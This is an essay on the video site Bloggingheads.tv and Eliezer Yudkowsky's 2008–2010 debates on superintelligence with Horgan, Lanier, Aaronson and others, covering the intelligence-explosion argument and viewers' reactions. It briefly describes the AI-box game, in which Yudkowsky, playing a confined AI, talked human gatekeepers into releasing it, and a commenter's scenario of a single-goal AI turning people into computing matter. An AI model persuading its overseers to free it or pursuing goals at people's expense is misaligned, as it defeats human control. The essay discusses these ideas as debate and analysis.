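# Bloggingheads.tv and its early video debates on AI risk

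## The website and the argument about AI in 2008

Bloggingheads.tv was an American website of long video conversations between two people, each on their own webcam. The journalists Robert Wright and Mickey Kaus launched it on 1 November 2005. Most of the conversations were about politics, but the Saturday ones were about science. From 2008 to 2010, the site posted five conversations in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, argued about machines more intelligent than people. He spoke with the science journalist John Horgan, the computer scientists Jaron Lanier and Scott Aaronson, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, and Wright.

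Yudkowsky already had an organisation and a readership. In 2000 he had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that worked on making advanced AI safe. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. He also wrote for Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. PeerInfinity's *Overcoming Bias* describes it as a group blog on the systematic mistakes that people make. In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded Less Wrong, a community blog, and seeded it with his older posts. The readers and writers of the two blogs are known as the rationalist community. That community later overlapped with effective altruism, a movement named in 2011 that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

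### How the site worked

The site grew out of long telephone calls between its founders, which Kaus told The New York Sun were more useful than anything he wrote. The Sun's profile, *Two Bloggers Set Up a Web Site To Go Head to Head*, appeared in November 2006, when the site drew about 150,000 visitors a month. In January 2007 Bob Rosencrans, a cable television pioneer and the founding chairman of the public-affairs channel C-SPAN, invested in the site along with a loose network of other investors, and the number of programmes grew quickly. From 24 October 2007 The New York Times ran selected segments in the opinion section of its video pages, but this does not show that Times readers saw the conversations about AI.

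Horgan and another science writer, George Johnson, regularly hosted the weekly "Science Saturday", which ran until 24 December 2011. Several well-known contributors left in 2009 in a dispute over creationist guests. Wright's Nonzero Foundation took over the site in January 2012. In April 2022 Wright announced that Bloggingheads would end and its remaining programmes would move to their own platforms. The old recordings were still online in December 2026.

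The site called its conversations "diavlogs", a blend of "dialogue" and "vlog". Benjamin Zimmer (2006), in *diavlog*, traced the word for the American Dialect Society to a December 2005 recording in which Wright announced a format "we call the diavlog". Wright later searched for the word and found that others had already coined it for something else.

Recording a Bloggingheads conversation took little equipment. *From blogger to blogginghead*, by the science writer Carl Zimmer (2007), describes how each speaker looked into a computer camera while talking to the other by telephone. The two then uploaded their recordings, and viewers watched them side by side for about an hour, without commercial breaks. In *Bloggingheads and the Old Challenges of New Tools*, Zimmer (2009) liked that people could talk at length rather than in soundbites, but he found it hard to treat the lens as a human face,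 and the phone lines crackled. The recordings were only lightly edited, and accidents stayed in. In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson apologised for not noticing that the sun would set while he was speaking.

Each video had a list of chapters with times below it. Bloggingheads.tv (2007) divided a talk between Wright and the journalist Andrew Sullivan into six chapters and provided boxes where viewers could enter start and stop times to share only that part. The founders called such links "dingalinks", after the site's engineer, Greg Dingle, whom Bloggingheads.tv now lists as its third co-founder. YouTube introduced links to a chosen moment in October 2008 (Willison, 2008), almost two years after the Sun had described the Bloggingheads version. In a post for Discover, the science writer Chris Mooney linked separately to seven segments of one conversation and pointed readers to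 about 81 comments on it.

This let people who argued in writing cite speech. In a comment on Yudkowsky's conversation with the policy writer Will Wilkinson, one reader cited the time 39:38 and objected that Yudkowsky seemed to call himself the first person to base rationality on quick intuition. Another reader corrected the quotation, pointing out that Yudkowsky had said "you're the first person" and meant Wilkinson.

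A blogger at Lawyers, Guns and Money complained in *I Hate Bloggingheads* that video was imprecise and hard to quote, and that even with bookmarks viewers had to sit through irrelevant talk. The blogger also argued that commenters on an ordinary blog talk with its author, whereas on Bloggingheads they could only talk about the speakers. The first complaint has held up better, because a timed link helps only someone who already knows where to look, and nobody can search an hour of speech as they would a blog post. MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) solved this problem for one of the AI dialogues, the 2010 conversation with Pigliucci, but it appeared more than two years after the conversation and took the work of two volunteers. The second complaint fits Yudkowsky's case less well, because he announced many of his conversations on the blogs where he wrote and could answer commenters there.

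### What Yudkowsky argued

Most viewers in 2008 would have known the word "Singularity", a loose term for a coming break in history caused by greater-than-human intelligence. Many people connected it with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made dated forecasts by extrapolating the growth of computing power. The blog post *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008) is typical. It recommended the Lanier dialogue, suggested that Yudkowsky might be "wildly optimistic" about the timescale, and appended a column on Kurzweil's forecasts of human-level AI by 2030 and vastly superhuman machines by 2045.

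Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on how long AI would take to reach a given level. In September 2007, interviewed for the *Artificial Intelligence & The Singularity* episode of the national radio programme Coast to Coast AM, he was sceptical of predictions for the 2020s because he thought nobody yet understood the mind well enough. He was concerned about what would happen once an AI became good at improving AI. It might find improvements that helped it to find larger ones, and so quickly reach superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

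Yudkowsky's most compact version of the idea is later than the dialogues. Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a written interview of 2016, asked why it was wrong to dismiss the Singularity as an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky replied with a simple model. Suppose that an AI makes an improvement of some size to itself, and that the improvement makes possible another one *k* times as large, which makes possible another, and so on. Taking the first gain as 1, the successive gains are

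1, *k*, *k*², *k*³, …

If *k* is 0.5, each gain is half the one before, so the total approaches twice the first gain but never exceeds it, however long the AI keeps trying. Yudkowsky called this outcome a fizzle. If *k* is 1.1, each gain is only a tenth larger than the last, but after fifty further rounds the latest gain is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times the first. All the gains together are then roughly 1,280 times the first.

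The model is expressed in rounds, each of which could take an hour or a decade, so it can't be used to predict a date. The value of *k* can also change between rounds. If it held at 1.1 for ten rounds and then dropped to 0.5, the total would level off at about 21 times the first gain. Yudkowsky accepted that an explosion requires *k* to stay above one for long enough, and that whether it would depends on properties of algorithms that nobody had measured.

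He did offer indirect evidence. Chess programs had surpassed the best human players with no sign of diminishing returns on further investment. Human brains are not vastly larger than those of chimpanzees, and the mutations that improved them would not have spread unless each had given an advantage. Signals in human nerve fibres travel at about a millionth of the speed of light, and he saw no reason to think the brain's software was closer to perfection than its hardware. These points strongly support the claim that intelligence can exceed the human level. They give weaker support for a *k* above one, because in each case programmers or natural selection made the improvements, rather than the mind itself. A sceptic could most reasonably object that they don't show what happens when a mind works on itself.

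According to Timelines, Yudkowsky realised at some point between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In his view, an AI pursues whatever goals its makers have built into it, and greater intelligence makes it better at achieving those goals without improving the goals themselves. An intelligence explosion would therefore not necessarily be good for people. He argued that getting the goals right must come first, because a system that designs its own successor will judge the design by the goals it already has. A mistake in those goals is likely to be carried forward, and after a fast explosion people may have no chance to correct it. He called an AI whose goals are good for humanity, and remain so, "Friendly AI".

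This fits poorly with the radio programme's 2007 summary, in which Yudkowsky expects that AIs "will be ethical". Most likely someone turned what he hoped to build into a forecast. In 2016 he told Horgan that outcomes "are not good by default" and that good ones would need hard work, which the people in charge might have little incentive to do. He also said his institute's efforts would prove unnecessary if there were no intelligence explosion, if engineers' methods for controlling weaker AIs also worked on stronger ones, or if moral truth were such that any sufficiently advanced mind was bound to act on it.

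### The dialogues from 2008 to 2012

Yudkowsky recorded at least eleven conversations for the site in these years, and fewer than half were about AI. Some of the others are easy to mistake for AI debates because of who took part. Hanson wrote in *BloggingHeads Hanson & Wilkinson* that he and Wilkinson discussed bias, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), social status, self-deception and disagreement. Yudkowsky and Wilkinson talked about Barack Obama for 23 minutes, then discussed rationality. Yudkowsky's two conversations with the astrophysicist Adam Frank were about religious experience and science, and Frank returned to that theme in *Foxes, Hedgehogs, Science and Knowing* (2009).

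Three of the announcements give no subject. Econlib (2009) recommended Hanson's dialogue with the economist Tyler Cowen as a taste of what it is like to argue with either man. In *My bloggingheads conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009), the statistician Andrew Gelman reported mainly that the conversation had been fun. The dialogue with Robert Greene, who writes about power, appears as a dated title in riceissa's list, *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*.

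| Date | Speakers | Subject | About AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Hanson and Wilkinson | Bias, cryonics, status, disagreement | No |
| 7 June 2008 | Yudkowsky and Horgan | The Singularity | Yes |
| By 2 November 2008 | Yudkowsky and Lanier | Whether AI is possible, and what it would mean | Yes |
| December 2008 | Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey | Research on ageing | No |
| January 2009 | Yudkowsky and Wilkinson | Obama; rationality | No |
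| March 2009 | Hanson and Cowen | Not stated | No sign of it |
| March 2009 | Yudkowsky and Frank | Religious experience and science | No |
| May 2009 | Yudkowsky and Frank | Science and spirituality | No |
| August 2009 | Yudkowsky and Aaronson | The Singularity; quantum mechanics | Yes |
| October 2009 | Yudkowsky and Gelman | Not stated | No sign of it |
| November 2009 | Yudkowsky and Greene | Not stated | No sign of it |
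| 2010 | Yudkowsky and Pigliucci | Whether a Singularity is plausible | Yes |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky and Wright | Machines more intelligent than people | Yes |
| 2011 and 2012 | None known | | |

The list by riceissa has no Bloggingheads post by Yudkowsky after November 2009, but it also omits the two dialogues of 2010, so it could be missing a later one too. In the best-known debate of 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion in person at Jane Street, a trading firm.

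### Were they the first?

Bloggingheads.tv calls itself the first website devoted to split-screen video dialogues "about politics and ideas". This claim is about the site's format, not about whether its AI debates were the first of their kind to be recorded.

Other recordings of the argument about superintelligence predate the dialogues. The Singularity Institute held its first Singularity Summit, a public conference, at Stanford on 13 May 2006, and talks were recorded there two years before the conversation with Horgan. The institute put an introductory video on YouTube in May 2007, and the radio interview followed that September. Yudkowsky had also faced opponents before, in three rounds of a text-only game between 2002 and 2005. He played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He succeeded each time, but the gatekeepers were playing a role, and they were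 not debating whether such an AI could ever exist.

That leaves the narrower claim that no one had previously filmed a debate between a believer in the intelligence explosion and a sceptic. Nobody has established this, and a single forgotten recording of a conference panel could disprove it.

A lecturer chooses which objections to answer, while a sceptic in a video debate can pick the premise that seems weakest and keep returning to it. Kaus similarly told The New York Sun that bloggers mostly link to their friends and have to face other opinions only when they must convince someone in real time. Yudkowsky's readers wanted him to have this kind of debate. When he asked them in June 2009, in *With whom shall I diavlog?*, many proposed Hanson, with whom he had argued about the intelligence explosion in a long exchange of blog posts the previous winter. One reader objected that the two would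 add little to what they had already written and that the benefit would come from hearing an outsider. Another thought that even old opponents would find it harder to talk past each other aloud, since either could interrupt.

Horgan, an outsider to the debate, later admitted that the first AI dialogue went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

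## 2008: Horgan and Lanier

The mistake was easy to make. Kurzweil often spoke at the Singularity Summits, and a Scientific American report on the 2009 summit called him director of the institute where Yudkowsky worked. Horgan debated Kurzweil at the 2008 summit, which he later described in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* as "a revival meeting for the faithful". The mistake weakened Horgan's case against Yudkowsky, because his most substantial objections were to ideas Yudkowsky did not hold.

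### Horgan and the charge of religion

Horgan's essay on the subject, "The Consciousness Conundrum", appeared that month in a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* (2008). He began by admitting that, at 54, with grey hair and a bad knee, he would love to believe that the Singularity was near. He ended by calling it "a religious rather than a scientific vision", in a passage that The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) quoted on 7 June, the day of the dialogue. Horgan borrowed the phrase "the rapture for nerds" from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. It refers to the moment when Jesus is supposed to carry the faithful off to heaven. Horgan found the yearning understandable, but he thought that scientists and engineers had real problems to work on, such as poverty, climate change and nuclear proliferation.

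The comparison to religion was common. IEEE Spectrum's editorial in the same issue was titled *Waiting for the Rapture*, although the editors said they had mostly chosen contributors who had neither embraced nor rejected the idea. Horgan also made the comparison in the dialogue, according to a commenter who summarized his charge as "this is just an apocalyptic religion".

His essay also made a scientific argument about the neural code, the rules by which brain cells' signals carry thoughts and perceptions. Nobody has cracked this code, and Horgan thought doing so was the hardest problem in science. According to IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, he inferred that if each person's mind is irreducible and unpredictable, it would be extremely difficult to extract one from a brain and move it to another medium. In Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, a later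 version of the essay, he wrote that most versions of the Singularity involve "bionic brain boosting".

In 2016 Yudkowsky listed his differences with Kurzweil for Horgan, several of them about the route to superintelligence. He doubted that the first superhuman minds would come from merging people with machines. He said that a century after the first cars, engineers could barely begin to fit a robotic exoskeleton to a horse, and a car would still be faster. He also did not expect brain science to supply the algorithms for the first powerful AIs, just as the first aeroplanes did not look like birds.

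Yudkowsky and Kurzweil also disagreed about dates. Kurzweil based his on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky considered AI a software problem, and thought a graph of hardware progress couldn't predict when it would be solved. He thought nobody could know whether strong self-improvement was near or far away, because nobody had a graph of progress towards it either. He also didn't accept that change in general was speeding up, and thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than in the forty years after that.

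Horgan's argument about the neural code is therefore a serious problem for anyone who hopes to upload a mind, but a much smaller one for Yudkowsky. It still has some force against him, because the human brain was the only example of general intelligence available to study in 2008, and nobody understood how it worked. This is a reason to expect that building general intelligence would be hard, but it doesn't show that engineers must copy the brain to do it.

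Horgan also seems to have brought up the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government programme of the 1980s that aimed to build intelligent computers and fell far short. A reader who later defended Horgan thought the project was worth discussing, because many viewers would have remembered it and Yudkowsky had to explain why one decade's failures are weak evidence about the long run. That answer works for a forecast without a date, but it would have helped Kurzweil less because his forecasts had dates.

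### Does a believer's motive matter?

Yudkowsky's fullest reply to the charge of religious thinking also dates from 2016, and he may have put it differently in the 2008 recording. He told Horgan that "you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He argued that some people will long for escape whether or not an intelligence explosion is possible, so their longing is poor evidence on whether it is. He compared the question to whether there are goblins in the closet, which a rational person would settle by opening the closet and looking rather than by reasoning that only foolish people believe in goblins.

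Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a viewer gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance, then learns that the idea has a hopeful and devoted following. Suppose also that such a following had a 90% chance of forming if the explosion is possible and a 95% chance if it is a fantasy. These numbers are invented and slightly favour Horgan's position. The viewer's estimate should fall to about 19%.

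Motive matters more when people rely on someone's word. Suppose the same viewer had gone from 20% to 50% because an apparently neutral expert endorsed the idea, and the viewer thought such an expert was four times as likely to endorse it if it was true than if it was false. If the viewer then learns that the expert would have endorsed it either way, the estimate should go back to 20%. Horgan's charge can cancel the authority of believers in this way, but a sceptic has to say something about AI itself to push the estimate lower than it would have been if the believers had never spoken.

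Few viewers could judge the technical premises for themselves, so Yudkowsky's credibility mattered in practice. The commenter who reported the charge called Horgan "a sloppy thinker" but thought Horgan had got the better of Yudkowsky, if the dialogue was a contest over the credibility of AI research. The commenter found the comparison with religion devastating "in its own somewhat illogical way" and thought Yudkowsky would need a better answer because he would hear it again.

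In *Superlative Summary* (2007), an exchange on the blog Amor Mundi, a participant had already answered the complaint that talk of a Singularity is "transcendentalizing" by saying that a stretch of rapid positive feedback in a machine's self-improvement just didn't seem transcendental. Yudkowsky could have added that he expected things to go badly by default. This counts against wishful thinking as the explanation of his belief, but it doesn't remove the likeness to religion altogether, because apocalyptic faiths also foretell ruin for most people.

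The comparison between religion and belief in the Singularity may work better as a description of people than as an argument about machines, and journalists have continued to use it that way. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, someone corresponding with Metz, a technology reporter, complained that Metz had focused on the comparison, and thought it inadequate even as an account of what the believers were thinking.

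### Lanier on machines and minds

The conversation with Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, went online on 1 November 2008 and lasted almost 85 minutes. Yudkowsky told readers of Overcoming Bias that he had ended up interviewing Lanier because he had been a little too reluctant to interrupt. *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* reproduced the chapter titles, which show the order of topics. Most of the detail comes from viewers' comments.

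Yudkowsky and Lanier began by discussing whether people are machines and whether machines can be people. *Future Salon speakers Jaron Lanier and Eliezer Yudkowsky square off* (Reetz, 2009) placed them at opposite ends of a range of views. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence arises from ordinary physics and evolution, so people should be able to study it and eventually build it. Lanier was one of the "humanists", who doubt that consciousness can be reduced to units that would work outside biology. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky protested that he was a humanist too. Another explained the misunderstanding by saying that Yudkowsky kept the values of traditional humanism but dropped its metaphysics, while Lanier seemed to think the values could not survive without the metaphysics.

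When discussing consciousness, Lanier could draw on an old joke about zombies, the philosophers' term for imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no inner experience. In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, he claimed that zombies can be detected only if they are philosophers, because they have a different philosophy, and that Daniel Dennett, who argued that science can fully explain consciousness, was obviously one. One commenter on the dialogue mocked the idea that anyone who disagrees must be a zombie, and another called the zombie argument stale and ridiculous. A third quoted Dennett's stock reply that he does have a soul, but it is made of lots of tiny robots.

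Another commenter, who had at first thought Lanier was talking nonsense, offered a better argument for his position. There is good evidence that large numbers can be written as the sum of three primes, so it is reasonable to expect this of a number nobody has checked. But no amount of such evidence suggests that North Dakota is the sum of three primes, because North Dakota is not a number. Similarly, the commenter argued, science's success in explaining objects might show nothing about consciousness, because consciousness perceives objects and is not one itself. The commenter was sure that the argument was coherent, but not that it was right.

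Even if it is right, it doesn't count against an intelligence explosion. A machine could design a better machine without consciously experiencing the process, and the consequences for people would be the same. The commenter noticed this too. Lanier had said that it makes no difference whether a computer can be intelligent, which is plainly wrong in the usual sense of "intelligent" but reasonable if he meant "conscious".

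A chapter called "Is there anything but quarks?" covered reductionism, the view that everything is made of basic physical parts and can in principle be explained by them. On this topic, a commenter argued that someone can believe minds are wholly physical and still doubt that computation is the right model of a brain, but wasn't sure whether Lanier was making that argument. The commenter thought Lanier's case against computation went further, and recommended more reasoned critics from inside the field, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientist Terry Winograd. They would have been harder for Yudkowsky to answer, since he couldn't have accused them of believing in magic.

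### IQ, Clippy and the "ideology" of AI

Lanier then attacked modern IQ tests because a three-digit score gives a false impression of precision. Commenters replied that rounding the score would only add error and permanently discard information. They were right about rounding, since a score of 113 that could easily be off by five points should be reported with that margin of error, not rounded to 110. Lanier's complaint would undermine Yudkowsky's forecast only if the forecast depended on ranking people and machines on a single scale. It depends only on machines outperforming people at nearly every task, especially designing AI.

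The last chapters were about the "ideology" of AI research, which Yudkowsky defended, and about Clippy, the animated paperclip that interrupted users of Microsoft Office with guesses about what they were trying to do. Lanier regarded Clippy as a pure expression of AI culture. One hostile commenter summarised his argument as the practical claim that it is better to reject the idea of thinking machines because people who believed in it have written bad software and will probably write more. Another asked in disbelief whether Clippy was a reason not to build superintelligent machines.

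Lanier's written work makes a stronger case than this. Edge's *Man Versus Machine* (2008), which has the same date as the dialogue, quotes his criticism of "cybernetic totalists", who in his view excuse the people responsible for whatever happens. He wrote that there is "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility". On this view, designers who think of a program as a mind will let it make decisions it is bad at, and its users will then adapt to it or blame it, even though the fault lies with whoever built it. According to a commenter, Lanier also seemed to blame that autumn's financial crisis partly on people who trusted overly simple models.

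This is a good argument about software design, and it applies whether or not a program is intelligent. It has little bearing on what software will eventually be able to do. Clippy failed because it guessed badly, and a program that guessed well would raise quite different problems.

### Which belief is false?

Lanier, like Horgan, called believers in AI religious. According to Reetz, Lanier said they could not investigate objectively because they wanted to overcome death and were already convinced that they could build a self-improving intelligence. Yudkowsky took this to mean that he himself believed something untrue, and wanted to know what it was.

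One commenter thought that the two stopped understanding each other at this point because Lanier was objecting to the size of the question, not calling any particular belief false. Science works best with one unknown and many things already known. If only one part of an experiment is doubtful, the experimenter knows where to look when the result is surprising, but if ten parts are doubtful, the result could mean almost anything. Knowledge therefore has to build outwards from what is already known. Someone who goes far beyond that ends up reasoning from premises that are perhaps half facts, which to Lanier resembled the way religious people reason.

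This is the best argument that either opponent made in 2008, and asking which one belief is false does not answer it. Each step of a forecast can be likely even when the whole forecast is unlikely. Suppose Yudkowsky's case requires four things: that people build an AI able to improve itself, that its gains keep growing, that its goals are bad, and that nobody can correct them in time. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 24%. Yudkowsky accepted the rule behind this calculation. He told Horgan in 2016 that serious forecasters must support every detail they add, because each detail makes a story less probable even as it makes the story more vivid.

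But the argument doesn't support Lanier's conclusion. A 24% chance of catastrophe would be an excellent reason to keep thinking about the subject. Anyone who is confident that no such machine will ever exist is also reasoning far beyond what is known. Too many unknowns should leave a person uncertain, but according to his critics, Lanier sounded sure that consciousness was beyond explanation.

Several listeners turned the charge of religion back on him for that reason. Reetz thought him "by far the more religious of the two", and compared the debate to one between a Baptist minister and a Catholic priest who each think they are the better atheist. A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought the comparison was overused and fitted neither man. In 2009, conservative critics of human enhancement complained in The New Atlantis that a supporter of enhancement had invoked religion to avoid a substantive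 debate with them.

Neither dialogue had much to do with danger. None of the Lanier chapter titles mentions it, but it may have come up in passing, since the blog that copied the titles said the two discussed what AI would mean for humanity. The surviving comments on the Horgan dialogue are about whether AI research is credible. The lack of attention to danger was probably unavoidable, since an opponent who doubts that a machine can think has no reason to discuss what goals it would have. As a result, Yudkowsky's most distinctive claim, that greater intelligence would not bring better goals, went largely unchallenged.

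### The commenters' verdicts

Most Overcoming Bias commenters on the Lanier dialogue sided with Yudkowsky, which is unsurprising because he wrote for the blog. They called Lanier slippery and muddled, disliked his frequent laughter and his appeals to his own experience, and praised Yudkowsky's patience. One viewer who had found Singularity enthusiasts off-putting became more sympathetic to them after watching Lanier fail to defend himself.

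A minority of commenters disagreed. One told Yudkowsky "Person to person - you lost", and was worried that so many others had sided with him. They thought Yudkowsky's logical tools were too narrow for Lanier's breadth, and that his remark about being reluctant to interrupt was an excuse. A harsher critic wrote that Yudkowsky lacked the mathematics to build an AI and was arguing from imagined evidence. Another, who had met Lanier, took Lanier's laughter as politeness from a frustrated man who had been having the same discussion for decades and shared almost no premises with Yudkowsky.

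That commenter also asked why nobody watching had changed their mind. Readers of the blog knew a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which says that two rational people who start from the same probabilities and know each other's current estimates cannot go on disagreeing. The commenter suggested that, by that standard, they should all have moved some way towards Lanier. The theorem does not apply so easily, because the two men seem to have started from different assumptions and Lanier gave no estimate for anyone to move towards.

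Others suggested who Yudkowsky should debate next. Two wanted Wright. Another compared the dialogue to debating creationists and asked for someone who thought roughly the way Yudkowsky did, so that they could discuss more technical matters.

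## 2009 and 2010: Aaronson, Pigliucci and Wright

Scott Aaronson came close to what that last commenter had asked for. He studies what computers, especially quantum computers, can and cannot do efficiently, and many people read both his blog and Yudkowsky's. Their conversation went online in August 2009 in a series sponsored by the Templeton Foundation, which funds work on science and religion. In the half on physics, Yudkowsky defended the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, but Aaronson was not convinced.

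Aaronson and Yudkowsky agreed more about AI than Yudkowsky had with Horgan or Lanier. Aaronson accepted that superhuman AI is physically possible. He later told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) that he saw "no reason to believe that the human brain represents the limit of intelligence" that physics allows. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about when such a machine would arrive and how people would build it.

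### Decades or millennia

One listener summarized Yudkowsky's timeline as one to ten decades and Aaronson's as a few thousand years. Counted from 2009, Yudkowsky's range is 2019 to 2109. He rarely gave dates, and a Less Wrong commenter congratulated him on finally offering some but called them "incredibly vague".

Aaronson's figure was less unusual at the time than it sounds now. Another comment also attributed "extremely large" estimates to Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, notes for an online discussion of a later book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reports that informed people's estimates ranged from a few decades to a thousand years.

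Viewers' replies suggest that the two men compared AI with animals, starting with the ant. An ant has roughly 250,000 brain cells and a person about 86 billion, or some 340,000 times as many. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by that factor in about 37 years. An estimate of thousands of years must therefore rest on the difficulty of the software, which Yudkowsky also considered the real obstacle. They disagreed about how much of the software people still had to discover.

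An engineer who commented on Aaronson's blog suspected that an ant's abilities come from a very long list of clever tricks, with no deep general principle behind them. In his own work, a general system had never been the right answer, and he had always had to tune specific techniques by hand. If more advanced intelligence works the same way, researchers will have to find the tricks one at a time. This described much of the software of 2009 fairly well, but programs that learn from examples have since replaced hand-tuned rules in many fields, including chess.

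Another reader doubted that any mind could deduce the rest of science alone in a room. It would have to run experiments, and experiments take time. In Yudkowsky's model of successive gains, this lengthens each round but doesn't change the size of the gains. An explosion could still happen, but it might be slow enough for people to notice and respond.

When someone asked what human intelligence does that computers were unlikely to do within twenty years, Aaronson replied, "Write your comment." Programs could write fluent comments on almost any subject well before the twenty years were up. One bad example does not refute a forecast of thousands of years, but progress since 2009 makes that forecast look much too long.

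Aaronson had also cited the Doomsday Argument in an earlier post, "The Singularity Is Far". The argument assumes that you are equally likely to be any of the people who will ever live. There is a 95% chance, then, that you are not among the first 5%, so the total will probably be no more than twenty times the number born so far. About 100 billion people have been born, which puts the limit at two trillion, far fewer than a galaxy full of uploaded minds. A Less Wrong commenter objected that the argument suggests only that humans like us have limited time left. The objection is a good one, because the argument is consistent with an AI killing everybody next century. Even if the reasoning is sound, it is evidence against the hopeful version of the Singularity but not against the outcome Yudkowsky fears.

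Aaronson told a hostile reader that Yudkowsky's obsession with the Singularity would be sensible for anyone who believed that it was near and that people's actions now had a realistic chance of affecting it in predictable ways. If the Singularity is thousands of years away, both beliefs are probably false, since whatever anyone worked out in 2009 would be long out of date by the time it mattered. But a person doesn't have to be sure it is near to worry about it. Someone who thought Aaronson nine times as likely to be right as Yudkowsky would still accept a 10% chance of human-level AI within a century.

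### Nine people in a basement

Aaronson also objected to the Singularity Institute's hope that a small, isolated team might build Friendly AI, which Less Wrong readers called the "nine people in the basement" picture. He said that science does not advance that way. At least one of those readers agreed, arguing that if Friendly AI needs a lot of new mathematics, an isolated effort is probably hopeless because mathematics advances through work done worldwide.

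A commenter on Aaronson's blog defended self-taught thinkers in general by citing the Wright brothers, who understood the control of aircraft better than their academic rivals. The brothers are a good example of a small team taking the last step, but they started from other people's published work on gliding. Another commenter quoted a bet by Kevin Kelly, co-founder of *Wired*, that smarter-than-human intelligence would come from Google and not from "two unknown guys in a garage". Aaronson has turned out to be largely right on this point, since large companies build the most capable systems and draw on decades of published research.

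If the objection is correct, the danger is, if anything, greater. A careful team working alone could take as long as it needed to get an AI's goals right, but when many groups build on the same published results, the least careful may finish first.

### Would an AI keep its values?

About 27 minutes into the recording, the conversation turned to whether an AI would keep the values its makers gave it. By one viewer's account, Yudkowsky asked why anybody who assumes a machine can hold one value stably should also assume that other values will get in and escape control. Aaronson answered that this is how humans work. The viewer thought Aaronson could have added that genes can't easily build values into a brain because it largely organises itself and they have only limited control over it.

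Yudkowsky's question is compelling if engineers write a machine's goals explicitly, because they then have a kind of control that genes lack. Aaronson's comparison fits better if a machine picks up its goals through learning, as people and today's AI systems do. But the comparison offers little reassurance, because shared biology limits how far human values drift, and a machine has no such biology.

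The 2008 dialogues had hardly touched on this danger, but Aaronson's readers argued about it at length. One of them explained that even a goal as harmless as "optimize this function" could be deadly, because an AI that cared about nothing else might turn matter, including people, into computers to help it optimize. Asked how exactly it would kill everyone, he conceded that an AI was unlikely to do so quickly by hijacking other machines and designing new technology in rapid succession. He also doubted that a purely mathematical program would come to model the physical world by itself. He worried more about AIs designed to act in the world, in a society that left more and more decisions to computers.

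Another reader asked whether people were projecting their own fanaticism onto machines, since humans already pursue efficiency or political unity to harmful extremes. The first disagreed, replying that evolution gave people many competing values that hold each other in check, and that a machine will lack them unless somebody puts them there. This argument is close to Yudkowsky's view and answers the charge of projection, but it does not show that anyone will build a machine with a single goal.

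Less Wrong's readers were lukewarm about the dialogue. One complained that it took place on home turf, with Yudkowsky repeating familiar arguments and Aaronson fighting "a rearguard action". Another found it a little bland because Aaronson likes to look for points of agreement. On Aaronson's blog, readers complained mostly about Yudkowsky's manner, which one called pushy and condescending. Aaronson said it had sometimes bothered him too, but he refused to dismiss an argument because its author sounded like a know-it-all child. He pointed out that he would sound just as exasperated explaining evolution to a creationist, though unlike Yudkowsky, he did not think Yudkowsky's views were as settled as evolution.

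### The dispute over creationist guests

In August 2009 Bloggingheads posted a Science Saturday conversation between the historian of science Ronald Numbers and the creationist Paul Nelson, in which nobody challenged Nelson's belief that the Earth is 6,000 years old. Then the linguist John McWhorter interviewed Michael Behe, a leading advocate of intelligent design, and told him how important his book was. The site took the recording down at McWhorter's request and later put it back. Zimmer and the cosmologist Sean Carroll complained to Wright by telephone, were dissatisfied with his answers, and stopped appearing on the site, as did others. Zimmer would take part in a forum on science only if everyone in it relied on peer-reviewed research directly relevant to the subject.

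Wright refused to promise that no creationist would appear again. In a reply quoted in the blog post *Sean Carroll and Carl Zimmer quit Bloggingheads for promoting creationism*, he said he would welcome a debate between Behe and the biologist Richard Dawkins. He also defended himself at length in a recording that Zimmer (2009) shared with his readers in *Robert Wright Speaks…*.

On 7 September, Yudkowsky (2009) announced in *Why I'm Staying On Bloggingheads.tv* that he would stay. In the comments, he called it "terrible" to have paired Behe with a non-opponent, but accepted that it was an honest mistake. He argued that creationists already had plenty of airtime, so it would be better to beat them in public. He suggested that a bright teaching assistant in jeans could do this if eminent scientists feared lending them prestige. Hanson added that a view with a 90% chance of being wrong has a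 10% chance of being right, and that people lose something if its advocates can't make their best case. Another commenter replied that physics journals don't publish every crank, and that scientists may reasonably protect the standing their work has earned.

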